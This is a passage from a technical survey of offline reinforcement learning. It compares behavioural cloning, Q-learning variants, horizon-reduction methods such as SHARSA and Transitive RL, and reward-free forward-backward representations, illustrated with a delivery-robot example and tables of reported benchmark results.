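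Stitching is easier in the Junction than it usually is, because both trips pass through exactly the same state. Trajectories in a continuous environment rarely cross, so the value network has to treat two nearby states as interchangeable. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, studied this in a grid where an agent moves boxes. The agent was trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and tested on moving them to the opposite quarter. A temporal-difference method was nearly perfect with one box and failed completely with four, often because it left the boxes in arrangements that did not occur in training.

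In a second test, the agent had to move more boxes than in training, but every arrangement it could reach was familiar. Some Monte Carlo methods also stitched successfully, and using a larger value network helped more than switching to temporal-difference learning. This does not directly contradict the finding about deeper transformers, because Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged a value network and let their agents collect 500 million transitions. It is still unclear whether a larger network would help as much with a fixed log.

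### When learning values beats cloning

Several studies, including the one by Mandlekar and colleagues, had found that cloning could do better than offline reinforcement learning on human demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues asked when the opposite should be true. Their guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm, given earlier, limits its expected loss to about √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N. For cloning, the corresponding bound is

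(C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

S is the number of states, N is the number of logged transitions, and H is the effective horizon. Both bounds omit logarithmic factors. In the cloning bound, the first term comes from the drivers' own mistakes and the second from states missing from the log.

Take a problem with 100 states, a horizon of 50 and nearly perfect coverage, C* = 1.01:

| Logged transitions | Bound for cloning | Bound for pessimistic learning |
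|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 80,000 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

No trajectory in this analysis can earn more than 1, so a bound of 1.2 guarantees nothing. The table also does not predict which method will do better at a given log size. Each number is only an upper limit on the loss, so the method with the higher limit may still do better, and the missing factors could move the crossing point far from 80,000. The comparison is more informative about what happens as the log grows. More data reduces the whole bound for pessimistic learning, but the bound for cloning stays above 0.25, because even a perfect copy repeats the drivers' mistakes. If those mistakes were harmless, the actual loss would be smaller.

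With perfect expert data, C* is 1 and the drivers' mistakes disappear from the bound. Kumar and colleagues proved that no offline method can then guarantee a loss much below SH/N, which cloning already achieves up to logarithmic factors. The remaining loss comes from states the expert never visited in the log. Unless they can generalise to those states, offline RL and cloning both have to guess there, and the logged rewards don't help.

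Even with expert data, value learning can beat copying if the robot starts from different places after deployment, or if only a few states are critical, meaning that few actions there work well. A robot arm can approach a cup in many ways, but has few good ways of grasping it. The robot can learn from rewards that many approaches work equally well, so it does not have to reproduce the expert's choice. This advantage disappears on a cliff path, where any wrong step is fatal.

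Kumar and colleagues also argue that noisy expert data can be better than an equal amount of perfect data, because it includes what happens after a mistake. Their bound for this case grows with √H, compared with H for cloning. But √H exceeds the maximum return of 1, so their experiments provide stronger support. These used CQL on simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, and the table gives success rates in per cent.

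| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The tuning used only the log, for example adding regularisation when the learned values became extremely negative. Cloning's reported score came from its best point during training, which gave it an advantage. CQL with noisy data also beat cloning with expert data on a set of seven Atari games. With human demonstrations of opening a door, however, cloning succeeded 86% of the time and tuned CQL 79%, and in a large maze with expert data CQL never reached the goal.

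A compromise that takes less computation is to learn the value of the drivers' own policy and improve on it once. This can miss a stitched route. Suppose the trip from Dock A to the Depot gave a reward of 0.5. The Junction is worth 0.5 under the drivers' policy, so driving there from Dock A is worth only 0.45, and after one improvement the robot chooses the Depot. A second improvement would account for the robot now always turning towards the Customer at the Junction, and would raise the value of that route to 0.9. On the Atari games with noisy data, one improvement did significantly worse than CQL, even though the researchers tuned it by playing the games.

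### From good values to good actions

An agent with accurate values can still act badly. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separated three possible causes of poor performance: inaccurate values, a poor method of turning values into a policy, and mistakes in states the agent meets only after deployment.

They trained the value function first and then held it fixed while training the policy, so that they could vary the amount of data for each separately. Across eight environments and 15,488 training runs, they combined three ways of learning values with three ways of obtaining a policy:

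- weighted cloning, as in IQL
- a gradient method with a cloning penalty, as in TD3+BC
- rejection sampling, which takes the best of several actions from a clone

The gradient method matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. The table shows some of the scores, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task and value method | Weighted cloning | Gradient method | Best of several samples |
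|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running, exploratory data, values of the behaviour policy | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large maze, one fixed goal, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm from images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The choice between these methods often mattered more than how the agent learned its values. The large maze with a fixed goal was an exception, because its rewards are rare and its routes long.

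Weighted cloning wastes information in several ways. It can only average logged actions, while the gradient method can move slightly beyond them if the values keep rising. A few transitions can also dominate training: a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one of e², so the policy overfits to a small part of the log. Since every weight is positive, a flexible network can also memorise all the logged actions, including the bad ones.

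To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues measured how far each policy's actions were from those of a near-optimal expert. They measured this error on the training states, on held-out states from the same log, and on the states the policy reached when it ran. They then let agents trained with IQL continue learning online in six simulated tasks. In many of the tasks, the error fell on the states the policy reached but stayed flat on both sets of logged states. The error on the states the policy reached was also the best predictor of its performance.

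This suggests that current algorithms may already learn nearly as much as they can about how to act in the states the log covers. Much of the remaining shortfall in performance comes from states outside the log. When Park and colleagues added noise to an expert's actions during data collection, performance generally improved, because the wider range of states mattered more than the worse actions. They recommend collecting data that covers a wide range of states, particularly around those a good policy would visit, even if this lowers its quality somewhat.

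If the log is already fixed, the agent can adjust each action just before taking it:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a)

The gradient ∇ₐQ points towards actions with higher estimated values, and β sets the size of the adjustment. The adjustment takes one extra line of code and no further training, and it improved on ordinary IQL in many of the eight tasks tested. But the agent then depends on its value network in the states that the log covers least, where extrapolation error may push the action in the wrong direction.

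## Why more data has not been enough for long tasks

If unfamiliar states cause much of the remaining shortfall, a large enough log should remove it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with logs up to a thousand times larger than usual, and the standard methods still never succeeded on the hardest task.

This is consistent with earlier reports that offline methods improve with scale, because most of those studies trained one large agent on more tasks, not necessarily longer or harder ones. In his essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park calls this the "width" axis and the ability to solve tasks that need longer chains of decisions the "depth" axis. Progress on one axis does not necessarily bring progress on the other.

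### How errors build up

In temporal-difference learning, any error in the network's estimate for one state becomes part of the target for the state before.

Suppose a robot is 1,000 steps from a goal worth 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. The correct value is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If every update is 0.001 too high, the estimate one step from the goal is 0.999 + 0.001 = 1. Two steps away it is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 = 1, and so on back to the start. The robot then cannot tell from its values whether it is getting closer, although every estimate is within 0.001 of its training target.

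In practice, errors in the value estimates vary in sign and partly cancel, but Q-learning takes the maximum over these estimates, which favours positive errors. A larger log supplies more rewards and next states, but the training targets still include the network's own estimates.

Next-token prediction, the training method behind language models, has no such chain. The target at each position is the word that came next in the text, so a bad prediction at one position does not alter the target at another. Behavioural cloning has the same advantage because its targets are the logged actions, though its mistakes can still compound when the policy runs.

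One remedy is to use more of the recorded rewards before relying on an estimate. An n-step return has the target

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a′)

With n = 50, the 1,000-step route needs only 20 backups. An error of 0.001 in each would raise the estimate at the start from 0.37 to 0.38.

However, the target includes whatever the drivers did during those n steps. For the delivery robot, a two-step return from Dock A covers the whole first trip, so it misses the stitched route to the Customer, just as a Monte Carlo method does. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that optimising over short segments may not preserve the best long-term behaviour without further assumptions.

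### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues chose four of the hardest OGBench-type tasks. In one, a robot arm must move eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm must solve a 20-button or 24-button version of "Lights Out", a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid must cross a giant maze.

Scripts generated the data without using the test goals. The robot arm moved random cubes to random places or pressed random buttons, and the humanoid walked to random positions. The logs contained no rewards, so the agents learned to reach whatever goal state they were given. Each task had logs of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. The arm's largest log held about 10 million separate movements, such as placing a cube.

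The researchers tested four methods:

- flow cloning, which copies the logged actions with a flow-matching policy
- IQL
- contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to distinguish states that really followed an action from random ones, and so needs no temporal-difference targets
- SAC+BC, a relative of TD3+BC whose policy chooses its actions partly at random

None of the methods solved the eight-cube task with any amount of data. On the 20-button puzzle, IQL scored 20% with 10 million transitions and 19% with a billion. With a billion transitions, it reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the other four.

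The test conditions favoured the methods. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, and the goal description left out irrelevant details such as the arm's own position. The researchers removed some test goals that might have required generalising beyond the data. They also tuned each method separately for each task, using the largest log.

They used the same scripts to collect logs for two shorter tasks, one with two cubes and one with a 16-button puzzle, to check that the data were good enough. The standard methods generally improved with more data on these tasks. Other methods later made progress on the full tasks with the same logs, so the data contained useful information.

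Larger models did not solve the problem either. The researchers enlarged SAC+BC up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, and the largest model took eight days to train. They also tried transformers, more expressive policies, larger batches, different learning rates and five times as much training. Some changes helped in the maze, but none worked across all four tasks.

### A lock with thousands of steps

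Park and colleagues built a simple task with known correct values so that they could look at the errors directly. The task has H states in a row, with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end.

The experiment compared two versions of DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One version used ordinary one-step targets and the other used 64-step targets. On the longest lock, information from the end has to pass through about 4,000 backups to reach the start with one-step targets, and 64 with 64-step targets.

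The one-step version's success rate fell faster as the lock grew. Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's value estimates were much less accurate, and their errors grew with distance from the end. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower-moving targets made little or no difference.

A longer lock also has more states to memorise, so the decline with length does not by itself show that errors accumulate. The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence, because both had to learn the same number of states. However, the 64-step version trained on runs of actions that were either all correct or all incorrect, so half of its data showed perfect behaviour over 64 steps, which is the best case for n-step returns.

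### SHARSA

Long tasks can also be hard for the policy. Even with perfect value estimates, a single network has to learn which small movement now leads to an arrangement of cubes a thousand steps later. A hierarchical policy splits this problem by first choosing an intermediate state, or subgoal, and then choosing actions to reach it.

Park and colleagues combined this with n-step values in a method called SHARSA. It works as follows, with n = 25 for the puzzles and n = 50 for the other tasks:

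1. A high-level clone learns to predict, from the current state and the final goal, the state that the log reached n steps later.
2. A low-level clone learns to predict the next action from the current state and that later state.
3. A value network learns how good each subgoal is for reaching the final goal, from n-step returns under the logged behaviour. It takes no maximum, so it does not seek out overestimated actions.
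4. When the agent runs, the high-level clone proposes 32 subgoals. The agent picks the one with the highest value, and the low-level clone chooses an action towards it.

The table gives success rates in per cent at the end of training. The maze results are for 100 million transitions and the others for a billion. Hierarchical cloning is SHARSA without the value network, so it follows the first subgoal that the high-level clone proposes.

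| Task | Flow cloning | IQL | Contrastive | SAC+BC | n-step SAC+BC | Hierarchical cloning | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 |
| 20-button puzzle | 0 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 71 | 5 | 96 |
| 24-button puzzle | 0 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 36 | 4 | 71 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 6 | 17 | 76 | 36 | 91 | 27 | 53 |

The results on the puzzles and the maze support the explanation that errors accumulate. SAC+BC and its n-step version used the same networks and, apart from the n-step targets, the same objectives. The n-step targets raised success on the 20-button puzzle from 16% to 71%.

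The results on the eight-cube task suggest that the difficulty lies in the policy instead. N-step returns achieved nothing on this task, while hierarchical cloning, which learns no values, succeeded 27% of the time. SHARSA did no better with a billion transitions, scoring 21%, down from 36% with 100 million. Nearly all its successes with the larger log were on one of the five goals.

### The case that Q-learning does not yet scale

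In his essay, Park notes that the most prominent successes of reinforcement learning, in board games, video games and language models, relied on methods that need fresh attempts from the current policy. He knows of no success on that scale from one-step temporal-difference learning. He attributes this to errors that build up in Q-learning's targets, a problem that other methods that scale well do not have. On long tasks, more data and larger models cannot easily compensate for these errors, as researchers found in the billion-transition study. Park concludes that current Q-learning will not scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, and that the field needs a new algorithm.

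The historical premise is the weakest. Fresh attempts are easy to generate in a game or with a language model, so the designers of those systems had little reason to depend on old data. This may partly explain why Q-learning has had no comparable success.

The assumption that the data was sufficient is also questionable, because the number of states usually grows with the horizon. If a table had 20 places for cubes, two cubes could stand in 380 arrangements and eight cubes in about 5 billion. A log of 10 million movements could cover only a tiny fraction of the eight-cube arrangements. The two-cube check therefore does not establish that the eight-cube log was large enough, and some of the failure may come from the need to generalise to new arrangements. This objection is weaker for the puzzles, where changing only the length of the backup made such a difference on the same data.

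There is also some evidence that value learning scales predictably. In *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a study by Hilton and colleagues in which a longer horizon mainly multiplied the resources an agent needed and did not much change the rate at which extra resources helped. Rybkin and colleagues found predictable scaling for several value-based methods. But in both studies the agents collected their own data, and Ma and colleagues caution that the studies cover only selected environments and models.

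All the tasks in the billion-transition study were simulated. This hardly weakens the negative result, since a method that fails with exact positions and a billion transitions is unlikely to do better with noisy cameras and less data. It matters more for the remedies, because n-step returns and SHARSA rely on the logged behaviour being nearly optimal over short stretches. That is plausible for a script that carries a cube straight to its destination, but less so for a person playing with the cubes, who may put one down halfway and pick up another.

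Park says that n-step returns and two-level hierarchies reduce the number of backups only by a constant factor. With n = 50, a 3,000-step task needs 60 backups, but a 30,000-step task needs 600. Increasing n to compensate would bring more of the drivers' mistakes into each target.

### Divide and conquer

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, try to avoid the constant factor by joining short routes into longer ones. If every action has a predictable result, the value of reaching a goal g from a state s is γ^d, where d is the smallest number of steps. Going through an intermediate state w cannot be shorter than the best route, so

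V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

with equality when w lies on a shortest route. The algorithm raises V(s, g) towards the best such product. Once it knows the values for routes of one step, it can work out those for two steps, then four, then eight. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 steps, where one-step learning would need about a thousand.

Trying every possible w would favour overestimated values, so the algorithm uses only states that lie between s and g in the same logged trajectory. It approximates the maximum with an expectile, as IQL does, and gives more weight to short routes because the longer ones depend on them. Drawing intermediate states from elsewhere in the log made performance much worse. But with this restriction, the algorithm never trains directly on a pair that no logged trip connects, such as Dock A and the Customer, so the network has to generalise to find the stitched route.

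The researchers used the billion-transition logs to compare Transitive RL with one-step temporal-difference learning and a Monte Carlo method that learns from the number of steps each logged route took. On the 20-button puzzle, Transitive RL succeeded 97% of the time, Monte Carlo 47% and one-step learning 19%. On the 24-button puzzle, the success rates were 51%, 37% and 13%. In the maze, Transitive RL and Monte Carlo both succeeded 79% of the time, while one-step learning succeeded 3% of the time. Transitive RL also matched the best n-step method on each task without anyone having to choose n.

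Fewer rounds do not guarantee smaller errors. Suppose every join added one extra step to a route's estimated length. A 1,024-step route requires 1,023 joins, even though they take only ten rounds, so its estimated length would be 2,047 steps. One-step backups with the same error per join would give the same estimate. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the number of rounds is.

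The researchers left out the eight-cube task because no method without a hierarchical policy had made real progress on it. Transitive RL also applies only to reaching goals and assumes that actions have predictable results. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) describes extending it to general rewards and chance outcomes as open problems.

### Valuing several actions at once

N-step returns blame an action for whatever the drivers did next. Action chunking avoids this by giving a value to a whole sequence of h actions:

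Q(s₀, a₀ … aₕ₋₁) ← r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰV(sₕ)

The drive from Dock A followed by the Store room exit now has a value of 0, but this gives no information about the value of the same drive followed by the Customer exit. The agent still needs only one backup for every h steps.

The estimate can be too high if the drivers reacted to what they saw along the way. Suppose the Customer exit is sometimes blocked, and drivers take it only when it is clear. Every logged sequence that ends with that exit succeeds, but a robot that commits to the sequence in advance will sometimes find the exit blocked. Long sequences are also hard for a policy to learn.

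*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) therefore uses long sequences only for learning values. A second value network estimates how good the first action or first few actions are if the best continuation follows. The policy chooses only those first actions, then observes the new state before choosing again. The table shows the paper's experimental success rates in per cent. "Full chunks" means that the policy also has to choose the whole sequence.

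| Task | Transitions | One-step | n-step | Full chunks | SHARSA | Decoupled chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 100 million | 47 | 93 | 20 | 83 | 98 |
| Four cubes | 100 million | 0 | 27 | 35 | 64 | 92 |
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0 | 9 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| 24-button puzzle | 1 billion | 19 | 91 | 28 | 64 | 83 |

These results reproduce the failure of one-step learning on eight cubes, though two of the three researchers had also worked on the original study. The rest of the algorithm also matters a lot. N-step learning scored 91% on the 24-button puzzle here but 36% in the earlier study, which obtained its policy differently and used smaller batches.

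Two methods build on the same idea. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) trains a value network for single actions and uses a second network, which values chunks of actions, to keep the first network's estimates from drifting. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) adds subgoals, so the chunked values only have to cover the distance to the next subgoal.

### Distant goals as poor training examples

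Accurate values may not be enough if training on distant goals damages the policy itself. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) tested this by giving trained policies a perfect planner, which always supplied the best nearby subgoal, so the policies never had to reach a distant goal on their own. Cloned policies that had trained on more distant goals still did much worse. The drop was smaller for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

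More data has not been enough for long tasks because a distant goal gives little information about the next action. An arm can move three cubes to their final places in six orders, so the final arrangement hardly indicates which cube to pick up first. With eight cubes there are 40,320 orders. A network trained on such examples learns to rely on the current state and largely ignore the goal, even when the goal is close. This may be why hierarchical cloning helped with the eight cubes when n-step returns did not, since its low-level policy trains only on nearby goals.

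As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues first train a policy only on nearby goals. They then train the full policy to match the first policy's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly. This raised success from 4% to 30% with three cubes, but only from 0% to 3% with four, and it requires considerably more computation.

### Planning in a learned model

Park's other main candidate is training the agent inside a learned model, as MOPO and NEUBAY do. The model learns to predict the next state by supervised learning, so its training targets come from the log and do not accumulate errors. The agent can then generate as many attempts in the model as it needs.

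The errors return when the model runs on its own predictions. If it predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets a whole 1,000-step trajectory right only 37% of the time. NEUBAY did poorly in mazes. The billion-transition study did not test model-based methods, so it does not show whether they scale better on these tasks. Dreamer 4, covered in a later section, is a larger attempt to train an agent inside a learned model.

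## Learning from logs without rewards

The logs in the billion-transition study contained no rewards, and neither do many real logs. What an agent can learn from such a log depends on when the reward becomes available. Someone may have already labelled part of the log with rewards, or may choose the task only after training.

### Filling in the missing rewards

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has scored one trip to the Customer, which earned 1, and then finds records of many more trips without rewards. The owner could fill in every missing reward with 0. In 2022, researchers found that this crude method works surprisingly well, both in theory and in experiments.

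Giving the unscored rows a reward of 0 can work because nearly all the true rewards are 0 in a task that rewards only success. These rows also show where each action leads. If an unscored trip ran from Dock A to the Junction, the agent can join it to the scored trip and learn that Dock A is a good starting point.

Giving unscored trips a reward of 0 creates a bias against successes that nobody scored. If three of the new trips also went to the Customer, the log would contain rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the same exit, which average 0.25. The Customer exit would still beat exits worth 0, but it would lose to one worth 0.5 whose trips had all been scored. The error is cautious here because 0 is the lowest possible reward. If the task instead gave a reward of −1 for every step, 0 would be the highest reward, and the unscored behaviour would look best however bad it was.

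Another option is to learn a reward function from the scored rows and use it to fill in the missing rewards, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. This would restore the Customer exit to about 1. But the learned function must extrapolate to states that the scored rows omit, and Q-learning will favour any overestimate, as it did with the ramp. *The Provable Benefit of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu et al., 2023) therefore adds penalties to the learned rewards to prevent overestimation.

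Both options need a reward for at least part of the log. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* that one often cannot work out rewards for stored transitions, because the feedback comes only when the agent reaches its goal.

### Treating later states as goals

A log without rewards can still supply goals. *Hindsight relabelling* trains the goal-taking policies described earlier by using states that came later in the same trajectory as goals. Reaching the relabelled goal gives a reward of 1, so the delivery robot's first trip becomes a successful trip to the Store room. A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains about 500,000 pairs of a state and a later goal, so even aimless behaviour provides many successful examples.

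Training on such pairs is called *goal-conditioned learning*, and it often involves learning a value function Q(s, a, g) for each goal g. As earlier sections showed, cloned policies perform poorly on new combinations of start and goal, and all the methods perform poorly when the goal is far away.

A goal state also cannot express every task. Suppose reaching the Customer gives a reward of 1, but the short route crosses a wet floor, which gives a reward of −2. The short route takes two steps and returns −2 + 0.9 = −1.1. A dry route takes four steps and returns 0.9³ = 0.73. An agent whose goal is the Customer takes the short route, and no other goal state specifies both reaching the Customer and avoiding the wet floor. Running at two metres per second is not a single state either, since a robot can do it in many places and postures. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement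 Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) describes goal-reaching as a practical but limited case of zero-shot reinforcement learning, which produces a policy for a new reward without further training.

### Predicting visits instead of rewards

To handle general rewards, an agent can first learn where each action leads in the long run and leave the question of what those places are worth until later. The *successor measure* records the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits discounted:

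M(s, a, s′) = P(s₁ = s′) + γP(s₂ = s′) + γ²P(s₃ = s′) + …

The agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. If the delivery robot always takes the Customer exit, then the drive from Dock A has a successor measure of 1 for the Junction, 0.9 for the Customer and 0 for the Store room. For any reward that depends on the state the robot arrives in,

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

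where the sum runs over all states s′. A reward of 1 at the Customer gives the drive its familiar value of 0.9. If the owner decides to pay 0.5 at the Customer and 1 at the Junction, the value becomes 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, and the robot doesn't have to learn anything new to work this out.

Temporal-difference learning can estimate M without rewards. The target is one visit to the next state plus γ times the estimated visits from there. But a table of M would need an entry for every combination of state, action and future state. M also describes only one policy, and a new reward usually requires a different one.

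*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) addresses both problems with *forward-backward representations*. It labels each policy with a vector z of d numbers and replaces the table with a product of two other vectors of that length:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here M is the successor measure of the policy π_z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the log's states that are s′. The forward vector F summarises where the agent will go, and the backward vector B summarises how an agent can get to s′. The method has four steps:

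1. During training, draw many vectors z at random and adjust F and B until their products satisfy the temporal-difference rule for visits.
2. At the same time, train each policy π_z to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.
3. When someone specifies a reward, compute z as the average of r(s)B(s) over states from the log.
4. Run the policy π_z for that z.

Putting the approximation for M into the formula for Q shows why this works:

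Q(s, a) ≈ Σ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z)·z

The score that the policy maximises in step 2 is therefore its own Q-value for the new reward. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value under itself is optimal, so if the approximation were exact for every z, the method would give an optimal policy for any reward.

### A reward that the features cannot represent

Suppose the Junction has three open exits, to the Store room, the Customer and a Workshop. Every trip ends at its destination, and the log contains equally many trips to each, so ρ is 1/3 for each destination. The policy has nothing left to decide after the exit, so F does not depend on z here. With three numbers per vector, each destination could have a number to itself and the product would be exact. With only two, the network might learn these vectors:

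| Destination | B | F for the exit that leads there |
|---|---|---|
| Store room | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Customer | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Workshop | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |

For the Store room exit, the product predicts 3 × 1/3 = 1 visit to the Store room, which is correct. For the Customer exit, it predicts half a visit to the Customer and half a visit to the Workshop. No other two-number vectors give a smaller total squared error. The next table shows how the robot then handles four rewards, with destinations in the same order.

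| Rewards | z | Scores of the exits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1/3, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | Correct |
| 0, 1, 1 | (0, 2/3) | 0, 1, 1 | Correct |
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1/3) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | Customer and Workshop tie |
| 0, 1, −1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | All three exits tie |

Under the last reward, the Customer is clearly good and the Workshop clearly bad, but the two cancel out in z. More trips would not help, because the log already covers every destination.

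### Training for tasks nobody has named

Longer vectors can represent more rewards, but they make the random tasks in step 1 less useful. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show that, for a random z of length 1, the variance of returns across policies averages

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d

The λs measure how much the policies differ along each direction of the feature space. Suppose a robot can vary only its speed and its turning, so two of the λs are 1 and the rest are 0. The average variance is 1 if d = 2, but only 0.02 if d = 100. When d = 100, good and bad policies earn nearly the same return on most training tasks, and noise can hide the difference.

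One remedy takes z from the log. It adds up the discounted features along a recorded stretch of behaviour and rescales the total to length 1, so the training tasks resemble the logged behaviour. This improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average across several environments and methods. The approach suits common benchmarks, which reward plausible movements such as walking and jumping, but it may work less well for more unusual requests.

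Training is also circular, since F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) avoids this by learning F and B for the behaviour policy alone and then deriving the new policies from F. Its training targets use only logged actions, so they avoid extrapolation error. But the method improves on the drivers' policy only once, so it can miss a stitched route, as in the trip to the Depot.

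### Other ways to learn the features

Several alternative methods learn state features φ(s) and then predict the discounted sum of those features under each policy. Given a reward r(s), they choose z by least squares so that φ(s)·z approximates it. Hilbert-representation policies (HILP, 2024) use features in which the distance between two states reflects how many steps apart they are. TD-JEPA (2026) learns features by predicting the features of future states.

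*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on nine OGBench tasks. The table gives percentage success rates for seven of them, with z chosen by least squares.

| Task and log | HILP | Forward-backward | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, purposeful travel | 74.3 | 77.5 | 63.1 |
| Medium maze, short trips | 26.3 | 69.9 | 54.5 |
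| Medium maze, random exploration | 2.4 | 50.3 | 15.1 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 84.5 | 50.4 | 20.3 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm, mixed objects | 26.3 | 7.6 | 37.9 |
| Robot arm, 3×3 button puzzle | 2.4 | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| Average of all nine | 31.1 | 40.8 | 32.6 |

Forward-backward representations perform best in the mazes, HILP with one cube, and TD-JEPA with mixed objects. All three almost always fail with two cubes.

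These tasks reward reaching a goal, so a goal-conditioned agent can attempt them too. With HILP's features, such an agent succeeded in 37.7% of attempts, against 31.1% for the zero-shot version. The ability to handle other rewards therefore lowered the success rate somewhat on tasks that a single goal can express.

### Which logs are enough

Yarats and colleagues introduced ExORL, a collection of simulated data, in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022). They let agents explore without a task reward and computed rewards for the recordings afterwards. Ordinary off-policy algorithms trained on these logs matched or beat algorithms designed for offline learning. This agrees with the earlier account of extrapolation error, because algorithms can learn from an exploring agent's log which actions are bad.

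ExORL is now a standard test for zero-shot methods, so much of the evidence for them comes from logs with unusually broad coverage. This evidence also depends on a simulator in which a formula can compute the reward for any stored state.

Tu and colleagues' maze results suggest that broad coverage is not always enough. On the log of random exploration, the forward-backward agent succeeded half the time and HILP almost never. With camera images instead of exact positions, no method succeeded more than 0.1% of the time on that log, but the forward-backward agent reached 96.7% when the log came from purposeful travel.

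After training, a new reward may also lead a zero-shot agent to states the log barely covers. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far any policy departs from the log, using the ratio of visits to data that defines the coverage coefficient C*. The agent can get this estimate from F and B without further training. It then searches for a z with a high estimated return, with a penalty on ratios far from 1.

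Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains over existing methods. In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, however, the correction barely changed the forward-backward average, which was 40.8% without it and 40.2% with it. It raised success with mixed objects from 7.6% to 33.5% but lowered success in the medium maze with short trips from 69.9% to 51.9%. The calculation uses only logged pairs, so it does not directly account for time the policy spends on pairs outside the log.

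### A humanoid that also practised

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) achieved zero-shot control of a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, but its agent did not learn from a log alone. Training started with 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, adapted to the robot's body. The recordings contained no rewards or motor commands. The agent then practised without a task reward in thousands of simulations at once and learned its forward-backward representation from that experience.

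The recordings were used mainly to keep the agent's movements human-like. A second network learned to tell the agent's movements from the recorded ones, and the agent earned a bonus for movements that this network classified as human. Li and colleagues also wrote penalties for unsafe behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit. They note that the original forward-backward method works offline, while theirs learns online and does not need a log with full coverage. Their method's success is therefore little evidence of what an agent could learn from 40 recordings and no practice.

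The same network can follow a recorded movement, take up a pose or maximise a reward, depending on z. To prepare it for a physical robot, the researchers varied masses and friction in the simulator and limited the policy to what the robot's sensors can measure. It was 2.5% worse at following movements, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximising rewards than an idealised version without either change. In a second simulator, its results changed by less than 7%.

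On the physical robot, a single model followed dances, sports movements and several styles of walking. It responded to rewards for walking speed, wrist height and crouching, and adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. When someone dragged it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its pose. These demonstrations covered selected tasks and did not measure success rates.

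Computing z from a reward was less reliable. Each attempt used a random sample of stored states, and for one of the two rewards examined closely, a few samples led to very poor behaviour. The researchers also say that the range and quality of the robot's behaviour depend on the movements in the training recordings.

### How much "any reward" covers

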